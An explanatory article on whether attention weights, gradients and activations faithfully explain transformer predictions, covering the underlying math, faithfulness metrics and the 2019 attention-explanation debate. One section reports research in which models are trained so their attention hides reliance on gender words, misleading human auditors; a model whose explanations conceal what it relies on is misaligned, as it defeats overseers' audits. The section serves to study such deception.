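# Attention weights, gradients, hidden states and activations as explanations of transformer predictions

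## What attention weights, hidden states, activations and gradients are

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every possible output, such as every token that could come next. Almost all current large language models are transformers. On the way from the text to the score the network computes a great many intermediate numbers, and anyone who can run the model can record them. Researchers who want to know why a model made a particular prediction have mostly worked with four kinds of record:

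- An attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that one part of the model (an attention head) gives to one token when it gathers information for another.
- A hidden state is the vector, or list of numbers, that the model holds for one token after a given layer.
- An activation is any number or vector that the model computes on a given input. Hidden states are one kind.
- A gradient is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in an input or in an internal value.

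Each of these describes one run of the model on one text, so explanations based on them are local. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) uses that word for understanding the reasons behind one specific decision rather than the model's whole logic.

The four signals often rank the words of the same text differently. Choosing between them requires knowing where each one arises in the computation and defining what counts as a good explanation.

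### From the text to the logit

Suppose a language model receives the words "The capital of France is" and has to score candidates for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model computes these scores, in a form suited to explaining its predictions.

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector. A token's hidden state is therefore a running sum of its embedding and the updates so far, which researchers call the residual stream.

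Only the attention block moves information from one token to another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token j up to and including i (a model that writes from left to right has no access to later tokens) and divides by the square root of the head's dimension. The result is a score, sᵢⱼ. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are all positive and sum to 1:

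aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The head's output for token i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

A fourth learned matrix maps this sum back to the width of the hidden state. The queries and keys determine which positions a head takes information from, and the values determine what information it takes.

The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neuron activations. Each row of the second matrix is one neuron's output vector, so the block's output is a sum of these vectors weighted by the activations.

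After the last layer the model takes the final hidden state of the last token, here "is", and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each product is a logit, the raw score of one candidate, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final hidden state is a sum, so is the logit. If u is the column for "Paris", then

logit("Paris") = Σ (head outputs · u) + Σ (feed-forward outputs · u) + (embedding · u)

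where the sums run over all heads and all feed-forward blocks. There is a complication. Transformers also rescale the hidden state at several points to keep its size in check, and the logit splits up this neatly only if one treats the scaling factors as constants.

Llama, Qwen and Mistral models differ from the original design in some details. They use a simpler rescaling step, rotate queries and keys to encode the distance between two tokens, and use one projection of the hidden state to gate another in the feed-forward block. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reviews these changes. The models still compute a weighted sum inside each head and a running sum across layers, and most of what follows depends only on those two sums.

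### Where each signal arises and what it costs

The softmax inside each head produces the attention weights, so a single forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) yields all of them. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so for a prompt of a thousand tokens the last position has about a million attention weights. Any description of "the attention" on a word therefore depends on a choice of head, layer or averaging method. Attention weights are also never negative, so a head can give the same large weight to a token whether its value vector raises or lowers the logit of "Paris".

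The forward pass also produces hidden states and other activations. A vector has no sign by itself, but its dot product with a direction that matters for the output does. For instance, the sign of its dot product with u shows whether the vector raises or lowers the logit of "Paris". A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, but whether it raises or lowers a logit also depends on the neuron's output vector. Methods that use only a vector's length give a simple measure of size but lose the sign.

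Computing gradients requires a backward pass, which uses the chain rule to carry the derivative of the logit from the output back towards the input. One backward pass gives the gradient for every embedding and every internal value. The gradient for one token is a vector with as many entries as the embedding, and Ferrando and colleagues describe two ways of reducing it to a single number. The length of the vector, a common choice, measures how sensitive the output is to that token, but it is never negative, so the gradient's sign is lost. The dot product of the gradient with the embedding, called input times gradient, is a signed estimate of how much the token contributed. Integrated gradients, a refinement, takes more computation because it averages gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the real input and needs a gradient at every step.

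*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) derives how attention weights, value vectors and gradients are related inside an attention head. The gradient with respect to an attention weight is the dot product of the token's value vector and the gradient arriving at the head's output. The gradient with respect to the value vector is that arriving gradient multiplied by the attention weight, summed over positions if several attend to the token. The attention weight therefore measures how sensitive the head's output is to changes in the token's value vector. The effect of changing the weight itself depends on the value vector.

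Ablation, the removal of part of the input or of the model, serves mainly as a standard for checking the other signals. It shows whether the removed part raised or lowered the model's output, but every removal requires a new forward pass. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) calculate in *AttriBoT* that testing every passage in a text takes one pass per passage plus one for the intact text, so 200 sentences take 201 passes. They also describe three ways to reduce the computation. Storing the keys and values of the text before the removed passage saves about half the arithmetic. Further savings come from testing whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences within the promising ones, and from using a small model in place of a large one from the same family. Together these methods made the calculation more than 300 times faster in some settings, with some loss of accuracy.

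Interventions on internal parts of the model scale in the same way. Jantsch and colleagues compared the running times of activation patching and their own method. Activation patching replaces one internal activation per run with its value from another input, while their method uses one forward and one backward pass. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short factual prompts, patching took 15 seconds and their method took 5. On the longer passages of SQuAD v2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, patching took 5,371 seconds and their method took 129.

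### Attribution to tokens and to components

An attribution score measures how much a word of the input or a part of the model contributed to a prediction. Ferrando and colleagues separate input attribution, which is finding the tokens a prediction depended on, from component attribution, which is finding the heads, neurons or blocks it depended on. A user who wants to check whether a model relied on a particular document needs input attribution, and a researcher who wants to know how the model retrieves the name of a capital needs component attribution.

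The simplest component method, direct logit attribution, relies on the logit being a sum of component contributions. It multiplies a component's output by u to get the amount that component added to the score of "Paris". A head's output is itself a sum over attended positions, so the method can also split the head's contribution by position. Position j contributes its attention weight times its value, projected onto u. These figures cover only a component's direct effect on the logit. A head in an early layer may affect the answer mainly through what later layers do with its output, and Jantsch and colleagues point out that direct logit attribution does not measure that part.

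In the first layer, the split by position is roughly an input attribution, so whatever the head took from the position of "France" can be credited to that word. This does not hold in later layers, because the hidden state at that position has by then absorbed information from "capital" and every other token before it. An attention weight in a late layer applies to this mixture and only loosely to the word. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) suspected in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, that this mixing is why attention weights do not in general explain predictions faithfully.

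### Faithfulness and the usual ways to measure it

"Faithfully" is used here in the technical sense given by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model arrived at its output. Earlier work had often conflated the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and a sensible-looking explanation that has little to do with how the model got there may well be worse than no explanation.

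An explanation can be useful without being at all faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would quickly learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights were random. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also argue against classifying methods as simply faithful or unfaithful. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it goes wrong. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

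However, nobody can observe the "true reasoning process" directly, so all tests of faithfulness are proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating these tests as an open problem. The common tests assume that if a token mattered, removing it should change the output.

The leave-one-out effect applies this idea to one token or passage at a time. For a model output f and an input x it is

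effect of i = f(x) − f(x without i)

A positive effect means the token supported the output, and a negative effect means the output would have been stronger without it. For a language model that has written a whole response, Liu and colleagues define f as the log probability of that response, given the question and the context.

DeYoung and colleagues built two measures for rankings of tokens. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted, and r the set of tokens that an explanation ranks highest. Then

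comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction weakens when the supposedly important tokens are removed. A low sufficiency score is also good, since it means those tokens alone are enough to maintain the prediction. Newer papers often reverse these scales. Jantsch and colleagues measure "disruption", the probability left after blanking the top tokens, and "recovery", the probability left after blanking all the others. On these measures, a faithful method has low disruption and high recovery.

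Both measures depend on how many tokens go into r. A deletion curve avoids the choice. One removes tokens in order of rank, plots the output after each step, and takes the area under the curve. The faster the output collapses, the smaller the area and the better the ranking. DeYoung and colleagues use a coarse version in which they remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and average the drop in probability:

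average over k of [m(x) − m(x without rₖ)]

where rₖ is the set of tokens removed at step k.

DeYoung and colleagues' results on movie reviews show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. Their classifier combined BERT, an early transformer, with a recurrent layer and one attention layer on top. They ranked the words of each review by attention weight, and also with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the text. The attention ranking agreed better with the passages human annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 would be perfect agreement). But removing LIME's top words lowered the prediction more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129.

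All these measures share the weakness that they run the model on altered text, and text can be altered in many ways. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several ways to "remove" a feature, such as setting it to zero, replacing it with a random sample, or letting another model fill the gap. The choice matters even in the smallest possible case.

### One head and three tokens

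Take a single attention head whose output goes straight to the logit. It gives three tokens the attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At full weight, the value vector of the first token would add 0.1 to the logit, that of the second 1.0, and that of the third −2.0. The head's output is the weighted sum:

o = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (−2.0) = 0.06 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.16

If the first token is removed, the other two weights, 0.3 and 0.1, grow to 0.75 and 0.25 because the weights have to sum to 1. The new output is 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × (−2.0) = 0.25. The leave-one-out effect of the first token is the original output minus the new one, 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09. The same calculation gives 0.36 for the second token and −0.24 for the third.

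| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, a | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value's effect on the logit, v | 0.1 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Contribution, a × v | 0.06 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Gradient for the score before softmax, a(v − o) | −0.036 | 0.252 | −0.216 |
| Leave-one-out effect, a(v − o)/(1 − a) | −0.09 | 0.36 | −0.24 |

The token with the most attention has the smallest leave-one-out effect, and that effect is negative, even though the token's contribution is positive (0.06). The contribution is what the output loses if we set the token's value to zero and leave its 60 percent of the attention unused. The leave-one-out effect accounts for the other tokens taking over that attention. It is negative because their average value (0.25) is higher than the first token's (0.1).

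There is a short formula behind the last row. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, prove it in two steps. When a token with weight a and value v drops out, the denominator of the softmax loses one term, and every other weight grows by the factor 1/(1 − a). The output without the token is therefore (o − av)/(1 − a). Subtracting this from the original output gives

o − (o − av)/(1 − a) = a(v − o)/(1 − a)

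A token's effect on an attention head's output depends on how much attention the token gets and how far its value vector is from what the head would output without it. A token that gets a lot of attention has almost no effect if its value vector is close to that output.

The numerator has a meaning of its own. It is the gradient of the output with respect to the token's score before the softmax. Jantsch and colleagues derive this in an appendix. Raising the score sᵢ of token i by a little raises its own weight at the rate aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) and lowers the weight of every other token k at the rate aᵢaₖ. Multiplying each change by the corresponding value and adding up leaves

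∂o/∂sᵢ = aᵢvᵢ − aᵢ Σₖ aₖvₖ = aᵢ(vᵢ − o)

where the sum runs over all tokens, i included. In *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) the difference between a token's value and the weighted average appears under a name from reinforcement learning, the "advantage". During training, the model learns to attend more to tokens whose value is better than average and less to the rest.

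The gradient measures the effect of a small change in a token's score, whereas removing the token is equivalent to setting its score to minus infinity. The effect of removal is larger in magnitude than the gradient by a factor of 1/(1 − a), where a is the token's attention weight. This factor is 1.11 for a weight of 0.1, so the gradient approximates the effect of removal well, but it rises to 2.5 at 0.6 and 20 at 0.95. In a single head, the score gradient therefore always has the right sign but understates the effect of removing heavily attended tokens, so it can rank them too low.

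The formula has mostly been used in practice outside the debate about explanations. When a language model writes a long answer, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache, which takes up a lot of memory. Engineers save memory by discarding the tokens that seem to matter least, which used to mean those with the lowest attention weights. Goel and colleagues instead ranked tokens by the size of a(v − o)/(1 − a), with v and o as full vectors, and report that this improved every attention-based rule they tried, one of them by more than 30 percent on a set of long-text tasks. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the same reason: a token matters only if it gets some attention and its value differs from the current output. In that paper's experiments, though, the formula made only a minor difference, and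 most of the gain came from measuring attention from the tokens of a likely answer instead of from the end of the prompt.

*DropKV* (2026) extends the result to several tokens. If a group of tokens with total weight A is removed, the effect is the sum of their a(v − o) terms divided by 1 − A. In the example, removing the first and third tokens together leaves only the second, with an output of 1.0, so the joint effect is 0.16 − 1.0 = −0.84. The two separate effects sum to only −0.33. This is a problem for any explanation that gives each word one number, because such heat-maps presuppose, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, that the parts of the input contribute independently. Here that assumption fails in a single head with three tokens. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Liu and colleagues compared the effect of removing a whole paragraph with the sum of the effects of removing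 its sentences one by one, and found a correlation of 0.97 on a question-answering dataset. This may be because only a few sentences in such a task matter, which leaves little room for interaction.

The formula is exact for one head with a linear readout, assuming the remaining tokens keep their scores and values. Once layers are stacked, deleting a word from the text breaks that assumption, because it changes the hidden states of later tokens and therefore their queries, keys and values in every layer above. The attention weights in other heads also shift, and the feed-forward blocks respond nonlinearly to all these changes. Discarding a token from the cache has a much milder effect than deleting it from the text, because later tokens have already absorbed some of its information. A head in a late layer could therefore give "France" zero weight, and have a leave-one-out effect of zero for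 that position, even though the model would no longer answer "Paris" if the word were missing from the prompt.

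## The case that attention weights do not explain predictions

The text classifiers of the late 2010s were close to the simple case in which the removal formula is exact. A recurrent network processed the words in order and computed a hidden state at each position. A single attention layer then averaged the hidden states into one vector for the output layer. Most of these classifiers used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each hidden state could contain information from any word. Researchers often displayed the attention weights over the words as a heat map and took the highlighted words to be the reasons for the prediction.

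In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain predictions faithfully. They argued that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained LSTM classifiers on sentiment, topic, medical diagnosis, question answering and inference between sentences, and found that neither expectation held consistently.

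### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out effects

For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight, gradient size and leave-one-out effect. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 is perfect agreement, and unrelated rankings score about 0. They held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so the gradient measures how the output responds to a change in a word when the attention on it stays the same. For comparison, they trained a simpler "averaging" model, in which each vector that the attention layer weights comes from a single word.

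The table gives the average τ for each dataset. Cells with several figures have one per class or, for bAbI, one per task.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients (LSTM) | Attention and leave-one-out (LSTM) | Attention and gradients (averaging model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, sentiment of sentences | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB, sentiment of film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
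| Tweets on drug reactions | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.40 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News, world or business | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes, hospital records | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Anemia, hospital records | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| CNN, questions on news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
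| bAbI, three reasoning tasks | 0.23, 0.17, 0.30 | 0.23, 0.11, 0.31 | 0.66, 0.84, 0.76 |
| SNLI, inference | 0.36, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.43, 0.44 | 0.54, 0.59, 0.53 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, where chance would give half. Part of the disagreement could be noise, since most words in a long text hardly matter and their order is nearly arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that gradients and leave-one-out effects agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. Noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects too.

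Results from the averaging model suggest that attention and gradients rank words differently in the LSTM because its hidden states mix information from several words. In the averaging model, each attention weight applies to a vector that comes from a single word, and the two rankings are similar.

In the best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing, but others later contested them. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, describes a study in which Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other explanation methods. The methods agreed only slightly with one another, and Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods should not count as a test of an explanation. This weakens the comparison with gradients, which Jain and Wallace themselves did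 not treat as ground truth. It weakens the leave-one-out results less, because those measure directly how the output changes when a word is missing.

### Different weights with the same prediction

To answer their second question, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights in the trained models and kept the hidden states fixed. First they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts, shuffling changed the output little even though a few words had most of the attention.

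They then used an optimiser to search for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the originals, that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical sets of weights to about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words. For many texts the search got close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlight "waste" and the adversarial ones highlight "was", but the model's output is 0.01 with both. Jain and Wallace print further examples from eight datasets and report the change in output for seven of them, which is between 0.001 and 0.006.

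The main exception was the diabetes task. When a hospital record led the model to predict diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in such records are nearly decisive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to this half of the paper. They argued that an attention heat-map can be one valid explanation among several, so finding another does not make the first one false. They also pointed out that no trained model had produced the adversarial weights. An LSTM classifier computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text. The search for adversarial weights was also easy, because a binary classifier outputs a single number and the average IMDB review has 179 tokens, which gives the search 179 weights to adjust.

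The three-token head from the earlier example shows how easily attention weights can change without changing the output. Its values add 0.1, 1.0 and −2.0 to the logit at full weight, and its attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If we change the weights by −0.10, +0.07 and +0.03, the changes sum to zero, and so do their effects on the logit, since −0.01 + 0.07 − 0.06 = 0. Any multiple of this change therefore leaves the output unchanged, as long as all the weights stay positive.

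| Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.06 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 + 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.01 + 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.16 |

The first token can have 90 percent of the attention or 10 percent, and the logit is the same.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out when different attention weights give the same output from a transformer's attention head. If the value vectors have d entries and the text has n tokens, a change to the weights preserves the output when its effects cancel out in each of the d entries. The changes must also sum to zero for the new weights to be valid. These conditions give d + 1 linear equations in n unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions when n is greater than d + 1. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough change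 in any of these directions keeps them positive. In BERT-base, d = 64 for each head, so for any text of 66 tokens or more, infinitely many sets of weights give the same head output and the same prediction. When one token has nearly all the attention, however, the possible changes to the weights can be extremely small.

As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that does not affect the head's output. In the three-token example, every row of the table has the same effective attention, roughly 0.003, 0.032 and −0.064. These numbers can be negative and no longer sum to 1, so they cannot be read as shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, which gives a unique set of weights that still form a probability distribution.

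The proof lets the attention weights vary freely while the values stay fixed, but a head computes those weights from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the size of the key vectors therefore also matters, and that attention weights may be more identifiable than the original proof suggests. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly objected that nobody had shown a model producing the alternative weights. The mathematics shows that the prediction does not determine the weights, so a heat-map cannot by itself establish that the highlighted words caused the prediction, though it still accurately records the weights the head used.

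### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on Jain and Wallace's binary classification tasks, each treating attention as part of a trained model. The table gives the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, for the four datasets they focused on.

| Model and source of its attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
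| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained LSTM classifiers that had to give every word equal attention. Scores barely fell on the two news datasets, from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both datasets because attention can hardly explain the predictions of a model that does not need it. The lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's classification results, those for 20 Newsgroups, thus come from a task in which learned attention weights barely improved performance.

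The second test measured how much attention varies by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On SST the attention weights hardly changed from one model to the next, so the adversarial weights there are unusual. In diabetes records that the model classed as negative, the weights varied widely, so Jain and Wallace's large divergences on those records are less impressive.

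Next they froze the LSTM's attention weights and used them in a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On all four datasets, this model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The LSTM's attention evidently picks out words that are informative about the correct label. This does not establish that the weights are faithful, because a word can be informative about the label even if the LSTM's prediction did not depend on it.

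The last test replaced the search for adversarial weights with the training of an adversarial model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible, with the loss

prediction difference − λ × attention difference

where λ sets how much the second aim counts. They obtained models that were as accurate as the originals, whose predictions differed by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average, and whose attention diverged by 0.41 to 0.51 on the scale that ends at 0.69. So trained models with very different attention and nearly the same predictions do exist, though the differences are smaller than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. Adversarial weights were also poor guides for the word-by-word model, except on the anemia task. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that ordinary training gives attention weights some real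 meaning. They also conceded that their adversaries should worry anyone who looks to attention for the one true account of a prediction.

### Removing the weights one after another

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly by importance, regardless of what those states contain. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by star rating, with five or ten classes. Some applied attention to all the words of a text and others to its sentences. To measure the importance of a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the others to sum to 1 again. The formula a(v − o)/(1 − a) describes this removal, and because the output layer was linear, it gives the exact change in each logit.

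Removing the hidden state with the most attention usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but the changes were often tiny. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84 to 90 percent of texts, even though most texts had ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because documents are repetitive, so any one of several sentences can be enough to identify the topic.

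They therefore kept removing hidden states, starting from the top of a ranking, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Besides attention, they ranked hidden states by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. In every model with an encoder (a recurrent or convolutional layer that mixes information between words before the attention layer), the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention outnumbered those on which it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. The product often did slightly better than the gradient alone.

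The removal formula makes this result less surprising. An attention ranking uses only the weight a, while the gradient with respect to an attention weight reflects the value v. Since the output o is the same for every token, ranking tokens by this gradient gives the same order as ranking them by v − o. Serrano and Smith's result implies that differences between values mattered more in these models than differences between weights.

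In models without an encoder, by contrast, attention ranked the hidden states about as well as gradients did, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's finding with the averaging model. Where a recurrent layer had spread the evidence over the whole text, the class often changed only after a large share of the hidden states had been removed, whichever ranking was used, so even the better rankings gave no short explanation.

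### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether somebody could train a model to use certain words while its attention weights suggest otherwise. They chose a set of "impermissible" words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − A)

where A is the total attention on those words. The penalty is zero when the words get no attention and grows without limit as A approaches 1.

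One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The impermissible words were gender words such as "she" and "Mr.", and Pruthi and colleagues had selected the data so that gender helped with the prediction. An LSTM classifier gave these words about half of its attention. Its accuracy was 96.4 percent with them and 93.3 percent without them. When trained with the penalty, it still reached 96.4 percent but gave the gender words only 0.08 percent of its attention. The method failed in one case, a sentiment task with irrelevant sentences added to each review, where the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to about 61 percent.

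The models stayed accurate in at least two ways. On a task of identifying gender from pronouns, Pruthi and colleagues removed the small amount of attention that remained on the pronouns after training, and the LSTM was still right more than 99 percent of the time because its recurrent layer had copied the information to neighbouring positions. A model without a recurrent layer fell to about 50 percent in the same test. It had learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which still made a sizeable contribution when multiplied by very small weights.

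They also showed three graduate students the occupation classifier's heat-maps for 50 predictions from each version. The students judged that gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions with the original attention and none with the manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender. The students' trust in the highlighted words dropped only from 3.0 to 2.67 on a scale of 1 to 4.

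This result is serious for audits, because a company that controls the training can make a biased model's attention weights look unbiased. It is weaker evidence against using attention to explain models that nobody has trained to deceive. It shows that low attention to a word does not prove such a model ignored the word, but it gives no estimate of how often these models rely on words that get little attention.

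### From one attention layer to a deep transformer

Most of this evidence comes from models with one attention layer, and only some of it applies to transformers.

Hidden states mix information from different words, and the mixing increases with depth. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to the hidden state at its own position in BERT. The median share was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. A learned linear map could still identify 93 percent of the tokens from their hidden states in the last layer, but most of what an attention head takes from a position comes from elsewhere in the text.

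The argument about non-unique weights also applies to each attention head separately, and it affects more inputs as prompts get longer. Brunner and colleagues found that raw and effective attention in BERT are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens but diverge for longer texts, partly because much of the attention on separator tokens does not affect the output.

Transformers can also be trained to have misleading attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues penalized attention to impermissible words in whichever of BERT's heads attended to them most. On the occupation task, that head's attention to those words fell from 99.7 percent to less than 0.001 percent, while accuracy fell only from 97.2 to 97.1 percent. They had also blocked BERT from passing information between the impermissible words and the rest of the text, so an ordinary transformer would have more ways to use such words without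 this showing in its attention weights.

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reports that shuffling the attention weights hardly affected recurrent classifiers of single texts but substantially reduced the performance of models built on self-attention, which transformers use. This makes sense because a recurrent layer moves information between words regardless of the attention layer, while a transformer moves it only through attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about models that do not need attention therefore cannot apply to a whole transformer, although it can apply to single heads. Sensitivity to shuffling is still only weak support for heat-maps, because it shows that the pattern of weights matters for the computation, but a word with a large weight could still have little effect.

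The correlations from 2019 have no direct counterpart in transformers either, because a transformer has no single set of attention weights. In their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), who each co-wrote one of the two opposing papers, describe a simplified approach for BERT that combines the last layer's heads and uses only the attention from the classification token. A poor result for the combined weights would not rule out a good result for particular heads.

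### How the dispute has moved since

By 2022 few researchers expected a single yes-or-no answer to whether attention weights explain predictions. Bibal and colleagues found that the answer depended on the task and the architecture. They also found that most papers had tested only one or two tasks of their own choosing, which made their conclusions hard to compare. Many papers had also judged faithfulness by comparing attention with gradients or LIME, which can mislead too.

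Some researchers have tried to make attention weights better explanations. Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep the hidden states of different words distinct, which made the attention weights both more faithful and more plausible. Others trained attention to match passages that people had highlighted. This makes heat-maps more convincing and often improves accuracy, but plausibility is not evidence of faithfulness. Another popular idea was to make models concentrate their attention on a few words, but Meister and colleagues found that this generally lowered the agreement between attention and other explanation methods.

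In their talk, Jain and Wiegreffe, who had been on opposite sides of the debate, agreed that adversarial weights exist and that attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation, depending on the dataset and the model. They said that attention in transformers was no longer very useful for explaining individual predictions, but they thought it still mattered for understanding the general mechanisms by which these models work.

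Publications from 2026 mostly treat the original dispute as background. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still cautions that attention scores may not explain an output. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe a shift from looking at attention patterns to removing or altering heads and measuring what changes. They see attention maps as a source of hypotheses for such experiments to test. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) applies the same approach to language models that generate text, redistributing 16 to 24 percent of the attention and checking whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. In a small experiment with 36 matched cases, *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*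 (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted into a model's context and found that the kind that received the most attention did not affect the model's behaviour.

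## The case for attention weights from selected heads

Researchers often get a single attention score per word from a transformer by averaging the attention weights over all its heads. If only a few dozen of a model's thousand or so heads carry information from the text to the answer, the average mostly reflects the other heads. Some researchers therefore argue that attention weights explain predictions when read from the right heads.

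### Heads with different functions

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy text from the prompt into the answer. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. For every token of the answer, they checked whether a head's largest attention weight fell on the same token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens for which this happened. After about 600 tests per model, only 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, and 45 to 73 percent scored 0.

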